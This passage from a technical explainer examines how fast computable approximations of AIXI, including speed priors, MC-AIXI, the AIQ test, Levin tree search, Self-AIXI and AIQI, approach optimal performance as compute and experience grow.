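| Omitted weight halves again (from 1/80 to 1/160) | 2 times | 10^24 times |

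In both columns a third rise of 0.01 is impossible, because only 0.005 is left to gain. With the first prior, each halving of the possible shortfall takes twice the compute, so compute grows exponentially with the number of halvings, and ten times the compute cuts the possible shortfall to a tenth. With the second prior, each halving roughly squares the total compute required. Whether more compute is worth having therefore depends on the prior, even though brute force takes twice as much compute for each extra bit in both cases.

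### The universal prior

The universal prior is harder on the agent than either of these. To see why, one needs to know how much weight lies at each level of complexity. Programs on the reference machine have to mark their own end, because no program may be the beginning of another. In effect, a program of j bits has to contain a description of the number j, which takes K(j) bits, and this leaves j − K(j) bits to choose freely. About 2^(j−K(j)) strings therefore have complexity j, up to a constant factor. An environment may do nothing more than display one of these strings, so there are at least about as many environments of complexity j. Each has weight 2^(−j), and their combined weight is about

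$$2^{\,j-K(j)}\cdot 2^{-j}=2^{-K(j)}$$

This weight depends on how hard j is to describe, and hardly at all on how large it is. As an extreme example, if a 49-bit program can specify a number the size of Graham's number, and the reference machine needs c more bits to use it, then environments whose complexity is about that number hold a weight of roughly 2^(−(49+c)). The omitted weight stays above this level until the agent includes programs whose length in bits is about the size of Graham's number, even if each program could run for an unlimited time.

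The same reasoning rules out every computable rate. Suppose the omitted weight at length l is at most f(l), where f is computable and falls steadily towards zero. For each whole number k, let l_k be the first length at which f drops below 2^(−k). A program can find l_k from k and the definition of f, so l_k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits to describe, plus a constant. Environments with a complexity of about l_k therefore have a total weight of at least c/k², for some constant c > 0. For a length limit between l_k and l_(k+1), the omitted weight should be below 2^(−k). But the environments with a complexity of about l_(k+1) are still omitted, and their weight alone is at least c/(k+1)². Since 2^(−k) falls much faster than c/(k+1)², the bound f fails for every large enough limit.

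Compute must grow even faster when running time is limited. A single program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), so to bring the omitted weight below 2^(−n), the agent has to include every n-bit program that ever responds. The time this requires, like the busy beaver function, outgrows every computable function of n. No computable schedule of budgets can therefore keep halving the omitted weight at regular intervals indefinitely. Hutter writes that a computation that approaches AIXI's choice converges "extremely slowly", too slowly to be of direct practical use. Running the programs in a cleverer order would not make the omitted weight shrink at a computable rate.

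This result limits the guarantee, but an agent's actual shortfall may be much smaller. It also describes only what happens eventually. In the example with Graham's number, if c is 20, the weight that stays out of reach is about 10^(−21), too small to noticeably affect any score. For a realistic compute budget, the unknown constants matter more than the eventual rate.

The guarantee can also overstate the loss from omitted environments, because it covers the worst case, in which AIXI earns the maximum reward there and the agent earns nothing. Most environments of high complexity are complex because they contain random detail, which AIXI cannot predict either. Suppose each environment in a large group stores a different random string of 1,000 bits and rewards the agent for guessing the next bit. An agent limited to programs of 80 bits includes none of these environments, but it can include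 a short program that treats each bit as a coin toss. It then guesses right about half the time, as AIXI does. The group's omitted weight may therefore be substantial even though the agent earns almost as much as AIXI.

Slow programs can have substitutes too. If a short program takes a trillion steps to produce a percept, a slightly longer one may store the percept and print it immediately. An agent that leaves out the slow program then still makes the same prediction, but gives it less weight. Nobody has a general method for calculating how much these effects reduce the shortfall, so the omitted weight remains the safe bound.

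### Speed priors

One response is to change the prior so that slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print the string x, the two priors are, up to a constant factor,

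$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

S_Fast is Schmidhuber's prior, and S_Kt is the variant in which doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has the same weight as a 25-bit program that takes 32. Filan and colleagues prove that all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. A limit of a million steps therefore excludes at most a millionth of the weight for slowness, so the number of steps needed no longer depends on the busy beaver function.

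To calculate either prior, S_Fast or S_Kt, a computer works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Each new phase adds longer programs and gives the shorter ones twice as many steps as before. Filan and colleagues show that after k phases, the part of a string's probability still missing is at most 2^(−k) for S_Fast and at most 2/(k+1) for S_Kt.

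| Phases | Total steps | S_Fast: missing at most | S_Kt: missing at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 × 10^7 | 10^(−6) | 0.095 |
| 40 | 9 × 10^13 | 10^(−12) | 0.049 |
| 92 | 9 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^(−28) | 0.022 |

These are real cases of the two rates compared earlier. The square in S_Fast gives each of the 2^j programs of length j a weight of at most 2^(−2j), so together they carry at most 2^(−j). S_Kt doesn't offset the number of long programs in this way. Bringing its bound down to one in a million would take about two million phases, and the number of steps would have about 600,000 digits. However, this bound assumes that every string of k + 1 bits is a program that prints x almost immediately, so the true remainder may be far smaller.

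Prediction requires an error that is small compared with the probability of the string, and that probability shrinks as the string gets longer. For a string of n bits, S_Fast may be as low as about 2^(−2n), which requires about 2n phases and a number of steps exponential in n. For S_Kt, the number of phases may itself be exponential, and the number of steps doubly exponential. Both priors take less computation on sequences that some program can generate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

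| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time for any string of n bits | at most exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| Time along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | at most exponential |
| Errors on such a sequence | of order log n | of order log n |
| Sequences that involve chance | no useful bound known | extra loss of order √(n log n) at most |

The last row applies to chance processes whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. S_Fast takes less computation than S_Kt but is at a disadvantage here, because it may give a string only about the square of its true probability. For a string of n coin flips, that is 2^(−2n) instead of 2^(−n). Filan and colleagues suspect that the good result for S_Kt does not hold for S_Fast.

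Putnam's argument also shows that neither prior can be a fast general-purpose predictor. If a computer could closely approximate one of them in polynomial time for every string, it could also generate, in polynomial time, a sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every step. This would contradict the predictor's bound of about log n errors on any sequence that can be generated in polynomial time.

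A speed prior also leaves the cost of program length in place. If a program of ℓ bits generates a sequence in f(n) steps, calculating S_Fast along it takes about

$$2^{2\ell}\cdot f(n)\cdot\log n$$

steps. Each bit of program length now costs a factor of four, compared with two in Levin search. For a 20-bit program the factor is about 10^12, and for a 40-bit program it is about 10^24. Polynomial time in n is therefore little help if the shortest fast program is long.

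Schmidhuber's prior also builds in the assumption that the world is quick to compute. Someone who accepts this can use a speed prior in the intelligence score too, which then mainly measures performance in environments that are quick to compute. If the score keeps the universal prior, an agent with a speed prior has no guarantee of approaching AIXI's score, because the agent and the score weight environments differently. Filan and colleagues' results also cover only prediction. If an agent plans with a speed prior by examining every future, each further step still multiplies the computation by 64 when there are 4 actions and 16 percepts, the same increase as adding six bits of program length.

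## Approximations that have been run, and their scores at different budgets

Brute force is feasible only in tiny domains. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) mention one such domain, repeated games where each player has two moves, in which AIXI was compared with another universal learner. For larger problems they built MC-AIXI, which avoids both of brute force's exponential computations by averaging over models much simpler than programs and by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all.

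### How MC-AIXI predicts

MC-AIXI encodes its actions, observations and rewards as bits and predicts each bit of the next observation and reward from the bits just before it. Its models are prediction suffix trees. A small tree might have three rules: after a 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.9; after a 1 and then a 0, with probability 0.3; after two 0s, with probability 0.6. The context depth, D, is the maximum number of recent bits a tree may use.

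The agent learns the probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed some context, it assigns probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit there being 1. The right tree is also unknown, so the agent averages over all trees of depth up to D. As in the universal prior, each bit in a tree's description halves the tree's weight. With D = 3, the tree above takes five bits and starts with a weight of 1/32.

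Laplace's rule fails to predict the alternating pattern 010101010. With D = 1, there are only two trees, each with a starting weight of 1/2. One ignores the previous bit, and the other keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The agent uses the first bit only as context, which leaves eight bits to predict. The first tree gives those eight bits a probability of about 0.001, and the second gives them about 0.075. The second tree then has 98.6% of the weight, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.89 to the next bit being 1.

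Nobody could calculate this average one tree at a time for long. There are 458,330 trees of depth up to 5 and about 4 × 10^22 of depth up to 7. At a depth of 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several problems, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, finds the exact average anyway. It keeps counts for every context n, and combines them from the longest contexts to the shortest:

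$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here KT_n is the probability that the counting rule assigns to all the bits seen in context n. The first term covers every tree that stops at n, and the second covers every tree that splits n into the longer contexts n0 and n1. A new bit changes only one chain of contexts, so each update takes about D steps.

Each extra bit of context roughly squares the number of models but adds only one step to each update, whereas each extra bit of program length doubles the computation needed for brute-force search.

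### What the trees leave out

The shortcut works because all the trees share the same counts, and programs in general have no such common structure. Suffix trees are also far less expressive than programs, because they cannot keep a running total and their predictions depend only on the last D bits. A short program can compute the digits of π, but as far as anyone knows, a suffix tree predicts them no better than it predicts coin flips. If an environment rewards the agent for repeating a signal from a thousand cycles earlier, no tree of depth 96 can predict that reward.

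Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio. Even in an environment that a suffix tree could describe, the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience if the tree is large.

Raising D gives MC-AIXI a longer memory but does not turn it into AIXI, because there are many computable environments it cannot model at any depth. The earlier argument that a bounded agent's score converges to AIXI's does not apply to MC-AIXI.

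One way to widen the class of models is to let the trees use any yes-or-no question about the history, instead of only recent bits. Context tree weighting stays just as fast, but someone has to supply the questions. Another way is to average two different mixtures, which gives a mixture over both sets of models. Veness and colleagues mention three much larger classes for which no fast method is available, because the time per prediction grows exponentially with D. The speed of MC-AIXI's predictions therefore depends on the particular class it uses.

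### How MC-AIXI plans

For tic-tac-toe, the agent has 9 actions, 19,683 possible observations and a horizon of 9. That makes about 10^47 possible futures, not counting rewards. MC-AIXI uses Monte Carlo tree search to examine a few thousand of them.

In each simulation, the agent picks an action, draws a percept at random from its own predictions, picks another action, and continues up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average for each situation in its search tree that the simulation passed through. In situations it has already explored, it picks the action with the highest value of

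$$\bar V_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}$$

where V̄_a is the average reward after action a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. T counts visits to the situation, T_a counts how often the agent tried a there, and C is a constant. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 after 90 tries and another has 0.5 after 10. With C = 1, the values are 0.83 and 1.18, so the agent tries the second action again. With C = 0.2, it prefers the first. Beyond the situations it has explored, the agent simulates random actions. Over many simulations the search concentrates on the most promising futures.

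The agent can stop at any time and take the action that looks best so far. The computation grows in proportion to the number of simulations, the horizon and the context depth.

Like AIXI, MC-AIXI explores when the information is worth the lost reward. But it counts only rewards within its short horizon, so Veness and colleagues also make it act at random some of the time. In one of the mazes, the share of random actions starts at 99.9% and falls to 37% after 10,000 cycles.

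### What the theorems promise

As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of a full search with the same model and horizon, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero. Veness and colleagues state this theorem without a convergence rate.

The result for prediction gives a rate of improvement with experience rather than computation. It assumes that the environment's rules never change, that each percept depends only on the last n cycles, and that D is large enough to cover those cycles. Under these assumptions, the sum of the squared prediction errors grows only as the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average squared error per cycle shrinks to zero.

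If the agent can recover from any mistake in such an environment, its average reward should also approach the best possible. Veness and colleagues concede that this last argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem behind it requires a countable set of models, while the counting rule averages over a continuous range of probabilities.

A proof that an agent eventually becomes optimal may give little information about how fast it learns. Active-LZ, an earlier learning agent, has such a proof for environments with a limited memory. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) compared it with MC-AIXI at rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. MC-AIXI played optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still not optimal after 100 million.

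### Eight small problems and Pacman

The longer of the two papers tests MC-AIXI on eight small problems with known solutions. The agent had to learn each one without being told the rules. The table shows the resources it used to come close to optimal play on an eight-core workstation. The last column is its average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles without random exploration.

| Problem | Context depth | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward |
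|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
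| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, but opening one after two reports that agree gives about 6.7. The agent must accept several small losses before it can expect a gain, and rare encounters with the tiger make its averages unreliable until it has run many simulations. In Extended Tiger, the agent must also listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door.

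In Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game, the agent needed a hundredth as many simulations as in Tiger but 200 times as much experience. The search is easy once the agent can predict its opponent, but learning to do so takes millions of cycles of experience, which more computation per decision cannot replace.

Veness and colleagues also varied the number of simulations while keeping the learned model fixed. Reward rose with more simulations. With 1,000, it was good on most problems, but the two Tiger problems needed more.

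Pacman was much harder. The game has about 10^60 states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent moved through a 17 by 17 maze with four ghosts and received only 16 bits of observation about nearby walls, food and ghosts. Its reward increased with both experience and the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which would have earned it more reward.

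### The same budget, used differently

How an agent uses its simulations can matter as much as how many it runs. Veness and colleagues ran the same number of simulations without a search tree, averaging the results for each first action and choosing all later actions at random. The reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger and from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors. On the other six problems, the reward differed by at most 0.03.

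The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. An agent can exploit this by playing scissors whenever the opponent is playing at random. It loses to rock in a third of those rounds, but after each such loss it can win the next round with paper. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, which MC-AIXI reached. An agent that plays at random until it loses to rock, and then plays paper, earns only 0.1 because it loses to rock less often.

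A change to the prediction model had an even larger effect. The version in the shorter, earlier paper used one mixture of trees for all the bits of a percept, while the later one used a separate mixture for each bit. In rock-paper-scissors, the required experience fell from a million cycles to 10,000, and the number of simulations fell from 10,000 to 5,000. In the cheese maze, the required experience fell from 50,000 cycles to 2,500. Tiger needed half as much experience, but 25,000 simulations instead of 10,000. These comparisons are rough, because the earlier paper lists the resources for optimal play and the later one lists them for near-optimal play.

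### Random programs as a test

The researchers chose these problems themselves. Legg and Veness instead used random programs as environments to estimate the Legg–Hutter score, and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions, such as moving a pointer, adding one to a memory cell or beginning a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, a program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of being sampled, so a plain average over the sample already has the right weights, without any need to calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

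The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores 0. The test discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which leaves out the slow environments that make the true score hard to compute. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, and raising it had no measurable effect on the results.

Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and many with 30 seemed incomprehensible. They used 10,000 samples for each agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. The error in an agent's average score shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many programs.

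Besides MC-AIXI and the random agent, they tested four simple learners. Freq mostly takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations. The other three are forms of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action separately for each observation. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected:

- MC-AIXI
- HLQ(λ), a form of Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate
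- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions
- Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning
- Freq
- the random agent

All the learners scored lower in shorter runs. MC-AIXI was the only one whose rank changed, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

Legg and Veness then varied MC-AIXI's budget in runs of 50,000 cycles. More simulations per decision consistently raised its score. Increasing the context depth also raised the score, but the gains appeared to level off at about 8 bits, although the error bars were too wide to be certain. A tree of depth 8 distinguishes at most 256 contexts, and one of depth 20 about a million, far more than an agent can learn about in 50,000 cycles. Legg and Veness suggest that greater depth may help in longer runs.

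Unlike AIXI's, the agent's high score does not follow from the definitions, because its prior covers suffix trees and the test uses BF programs. The results for search effort come closest to what the theory concerns, since they give an estimated Legg–Hutter score at several compute budgets.

### Reproductions and neural agents

Vadinský repeated the test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). Freq and the three Q-learning agents scored much as before, but MC-AIXI's scores differed. This weakens the evidence on search effort, because MC-AIXI is the only agent whose computation per decision Legg and Veness varied.

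Vadinský found that the number of available actions had some effect on the results, contrary to the original paper. He considers the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and its reference machine. He also thinks it may not be complex enough, since it only partly separates the agents. He adds that evaluating an agent with many settings fairly requires a demanding search through them. A budget that counts only the computation per decision leaves out this search.

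The test has since been used on neural networks. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two neural agents that adjust their policies directly, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). With little training, the three agents' scores differed greatly. The neural agents started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. After enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, so more training raised the neural agents' scores only to a level that the much simpler Q-learning also reached. This may be the limit of these agents or of what the test can measure. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the test to a neural form of Q-learning.

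### Sampling and enumeration

Sampling programs takes far less computation than enumerating them, so a test that samples can include programs too long for exhaustive search. In the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998, the test taker continues sequences whose complexity is known. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs, or about 2^41, on a very simple machine with three registers. If the number of runs grows by the same factor with each symbol, that factor is about 6.6, and a 30-symbol program would require about 4 × 10^24 runs. The AIQ test, which samples programs, needs to run such a program only once per trial.

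Sampling is an efficient way to estimate an average over all environments, but it saves an agent less, because the agent has to find the particular environment it is in. To learn from its history, the agent needs programs that reproduce that history, and a random program does so with a probability of only about 2^(−K), where K is the history's complexity. If K is 40 bits, the agent would have to draw about a trillion programs to expect one match.

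### What the results imply about a growth rate

The eight problems required between 250 and 25,000 simulations per decision. A hundredfold increase in compute would let brute force include programs about 6.6 bits longer. MC-AIXI's additional simulations only make its planning more accurate with the model it has already learned. They add no models, so the resulting gains don't measure how quickly the omitted weight shrinks.

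One can estimate a rate for planning from ordinary statistics. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.1, and the total reward varies by about 1 from one simulation to the next. The average of 100 simulations is typically off by 0.1, so the agent needs several hundred simulations of each action to tell which is better. For a difference of 0.01 it needs 100 times as many, but choosing correctly is worth only a tenth as much. By this estimate, halving the reward lost to inaccurate planning takes about four times the computation. That is much better than the rates for brute force under the universal prior, but it applies only to the loss from planning, because more simulations can't correct a model that leaves out the true environment.

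Small problems also have a maximum reward that is easy to reach. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average is 1/18 per round, or about 0.056, so an agent that has reached it gains nothing from further computation. If the curve levels off there, the agent has solved the problem, and the plateau is no evidence of whether the method would have kept improving on a harder one. The Pacman results don't have this limitation because the agent was still far from perfect, but they cover only one game.

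A better measurement would track how much computation an agent needs for near-optimal play as the environment becomes more complex. The eight problems differ in too many ways at once to provide this. Tic-tac-toe has by far the most possible observations, yet it required only a tenth as many simulations as Tiger, which has three possible observations.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the random actions in the simulations with learned ones. They trained a second context-tree predictor on the actions the search had chosen, and used its predictions to guide later simulations. This significantly improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze, and they saw similar behaviour on the other problems they tried.

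## Learned predictors in place of exhaustive search

Veness and colleagues' agent searched better when a predictor trained on the agent's earlier choices suggested which actions to simulate. For one family of search algorithms, a theorem quantifies how much such a predictor can reduce the search.

### Levin tree search

Levin search divides its time among all programs. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to puzzles in which the solver knows what each action does and can recognise a solution. The paper's algorithm, Levin tree search, explores a tree whose nodes are sequences of actions. A policy, such as a neural network, gives each possible next action a probability, and the probability π(n) of node n is the product of these probabilities along its sequence. Expanding a node means checking whether it solves the puzzle and, if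 not, adding the sequences that are one action longer. At each step, the algorithm expands the node with the lowest d(n)/π(n), where d(n) is the number of actions in the node's sequence.

A simpler search, which always expands the most probable node, can get stuck. Suppose one of two first actions has probability 1/2 and leads into an endless corridor with only one way forward. Every node in the corridor keeps the probability 1/2, so the search never reaches a solution of probability 1/4 under the other action. If the search instead expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, that ratio rises with every step along the corridor, and the search eventually turns to the other action.

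Orseau and colleagues prove that the number of nodes N expanded before the first solution is at most

$$N\le\min_{n\ \text{solves}}\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}$$

The proof uses the fact that, when the algorithm reaches a solution of cost c, every sequence it has expanded has a depth of at most c times its probability. The probabilities of the sequences at the tips of the explored tree add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most c. Every expanded sequence lies on the path to one of these tips, so the algorithm has expanded at most c sequences.

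The table gives the bound for a puzzle with four actions at each step.

| Probability the policy gives each right action | Bits left open per action | Bound for 20 actions | Bound for 40 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (uniform guesses) | 2 | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^13 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 164 | 2,706 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 24 | 59 |

Identifying the solution given the policy takes −log₂ π(n) bits. For a solution of 20 actions, this is 40 bits with uniform guesses and about three if the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.9. The search bound is the depth d times 2 to the power of this number, so each bit saved by better prediction halves the bound. Levin's bound of 2^ℓ · T has the same form, with program length ℓ in place of the number of bits and running time T in place of depth. The search still grows exponentially with depth unless the policy is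 certain, but each further action multiplies it by only about 1.1 with a probability of 0.9, compared with about four with uniform guesses.

The bound is somewhat loose, since a complete tree of depth 20 with four actions per node has only about 1.5 × 10^12 nodes, a fifteenth of the figure in the table. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) avoids counting shared ancestors twice by summing 1/π over all the nodes on the path. This gives 1.5 × 10^12 for uniform guesses, and 73 instead of 164 when each correct action has a probability of 0.9. The exponential growth is real, however, since *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) proves a lower bound that is smaller than the upper one by roughly a factor of the depth times the number of actions.

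The theorem's bound also depends only on the solution that takes the least search to reach. If half of all sequences of a certain length solve the puzzle, sampling sequences of that length at random finds one almost immediately, while Levin tree search may try every shorter sequence first.

### Where the guidance comes from

Probabilities add up to 1, so a policy can give a probability of 0.12 or more to at most eight of the 10^12 sequences of 20 actions. A fixed preference for certain sequences therefore helps with very few puzzles. To help with most of them, the policy has to infer likely actions from each puzzle, an ability that comes from either its designer or training.

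In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested a policy-guided search on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. With a policy that gave every move equal probability and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, the search solved 88 levels. With a trained neural network as the policy, it solved all 1,000, using about 6,600 expansions per level on average. The solutions averaged 40 moves.

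Training took 3.5 billion steps, about 530 times as many as the search needed for all 1,000 levels. Orseau and colleagues point out that a uniform search with that many steps would reach a depth of only 16 on a single level. LAMA, an established planning program that needs no training, also solved every level, with 3.2 million expansions against 6.6 million for the search with the learned policy. Two levels took more than half of those 6.6 million. On the other 998, the search with the learned policy needed about 2.7 million expansions and LAMA about 3.1 million. The network had learned only from the easiest 65% or so of levels, because it never solved harder ones during training.

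A search can become very long if the policy gives even one right action a tiny probability. If a solution takes 20 actions and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the bound on the search's length is 164. Lowering one of those probabilities to 0.0001 raises the bound to about 1.5 million. Mixing a uniform policy into each probability with a weight of 1% reduces that to about 65,000. In the Sokoban experiment, this change reduced the total number of expansions from 6.6 million to 5 million. Averaging the learned and uniform policies over whole sequences gives a firmer guarantee, because the resulting bound is at most twice the smaller of the two policies' bounds.

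The policy can also learn from the search. In the 2023 paper's procedure, the search first solves some easy problems, training on their solutions improves the policy, and the better policy then solves harder problems. Training minimises the bound itself, summed over the solutions found so far. The procedure needs some problems that a poor policy can already solve, because otherwise there would be no solutions to train on.

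The kind of policy matters too. The 2023 paper uses context models instead of a neural network. These models descend from the same data-compression research as the suffix trees in MC-AIXI. Each small predictor uses one feature of the puzzle, and the policy multiplies their probabilities. In one maze example with five predictors, none gives any action a probability above one third. Two give every action the same probability, but the other three each give low probability to some wrong actions, and the product gives the right action a probability close to 1. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the search with a neural network failed on most test problems, while the search with context models solved each one in a fraction of a second. The search with context models also solved Rubik's cubes in a few hundred expansions, where earlier learning methods had needed hundreds of thousands.

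Another kind of guidance is a sign of progress along the way. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis's 2024 paper gives the example of a tree with two branches at every node and one solution at depth 100. At depth 50 there are 1,000 marked nodes, and the solution lies below one of them. Levin tree search may need 2^99 expansions, or about 6 × 10^29. A search that first finds all the marked nodes and then starts afresh from each needs about 2 × 10^18. The paper's algorithm shares its time among searches that start from different nodes, in proportion to weights that the user supplies. If ordinary Levin tree search takes time T and q well-placed restarts are available, the new algorithm takes time of order

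$$q\,\sqrt[q]{T}$$

in the best case. For T = 10^12 and q = 4, that is about 4,000. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the distance between one sign of progress and the next.

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to reasoning steps written by a language model and uses the model's probabilities as the policy.

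All these results assume that the solver knows the effects of its actions, which AIXI does not. But a guide can also rank programs. If it assigns probability π(p) to an ℓ-bit program p with running time T, and Levin search divides its time according to these probabilities, the search finds p's solution in time T/π(p) instead of 2^ℓ · T. For an 80-bit program with probability 2^(−30), the search is 2^50 times shorter. At most 2^30 programs can have a probability that high, so the guide has to give the high probabilities to programs that are useful in the agent's world.

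### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

Brute-force planning examines every possible future before each decision. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues propose an agent that does without this search in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI has the same mixture of environments ξ as AIXI, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies it might itself be following. It updates the weight of each policy according to how well that policy has predicted the agent's own actions. It then chooses

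$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward the agent expects after the history h if it takes action a now and from then on behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI looks for the best action at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI maximises only over the present one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

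In a simple game played in short rounds, going left ends the round with a reward of 0.4. Going right gives no reward at first, but going right again gives a reward of 1. An agent that plans both steps goes right. If Self-AIXI's policy mixture assigns only a 30% chance that it would go right the second time, it values the first step right at 0.3 and goes left. It then never reaches the second step, so it never gets evidence that would correct the 30%.

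If the agent acts at random in one cycle out of ten, it sometimes goes right by chance. At the second step, going right gives an immediate reward of 1, so the agent goes right there 95% of the time. Once its policy mixture reflects this, going right at the first step has an expected reward of 0.95, and the agent starts to choose it. The agent learns the last step of the plan before the first, through repeated play, whereas AIXI would work out both steps before acting.

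Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and has the same maximal Legg–Hutter score. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, their proof depends on unjustified assumptions, including one about how well the agent can judge actions it does not take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a theorem that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that the agent must still explore enough to learn about its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* repairs the result by making the agent sometimes act at random. The modified agent's expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible, where ε depends on how often it acts at random.

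The repaired theorem still makes one substantial assumption, called a grain of truth, which is that the agent's mixture includes the agent's own policy. This is hard to arrange because an agent that runs every policy within some budget exceeds that budget itself, much as AIXItl exceeds its own time limit, so its policy is not in the mixture. The usual solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Such an oracle can be limit computable, but no program can supply its answers within a known time.

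### AIQI: predicting one's own reward

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee also drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward it will collect after each action. It averages over many predictors, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for a small share of actions that it chooses at random.

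AIQI can check a prediction about the next H cycles only when those cycles are over. It therefore keeps N separate series of predictions, with N at least as large as H, so that each result in a series is complete before the next prediction in that series is needed. If N is 10, for example, one series contains the predictions made in cycles 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the next contains those made in cycles 2, 12, 22 and so on.

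The main theorem assumes that rewards are discounted by at least a constant factor γ per cycle, and that the true distribution of AIQI's own rewards is among its predictors, which is again a grain-of-truth assumption. For any ε, there are then settings with which AIQI eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, with probability 1, in every environment of the chosen class. AIXI has no such guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent without random actions can meet this standard for any ε below 1/4.

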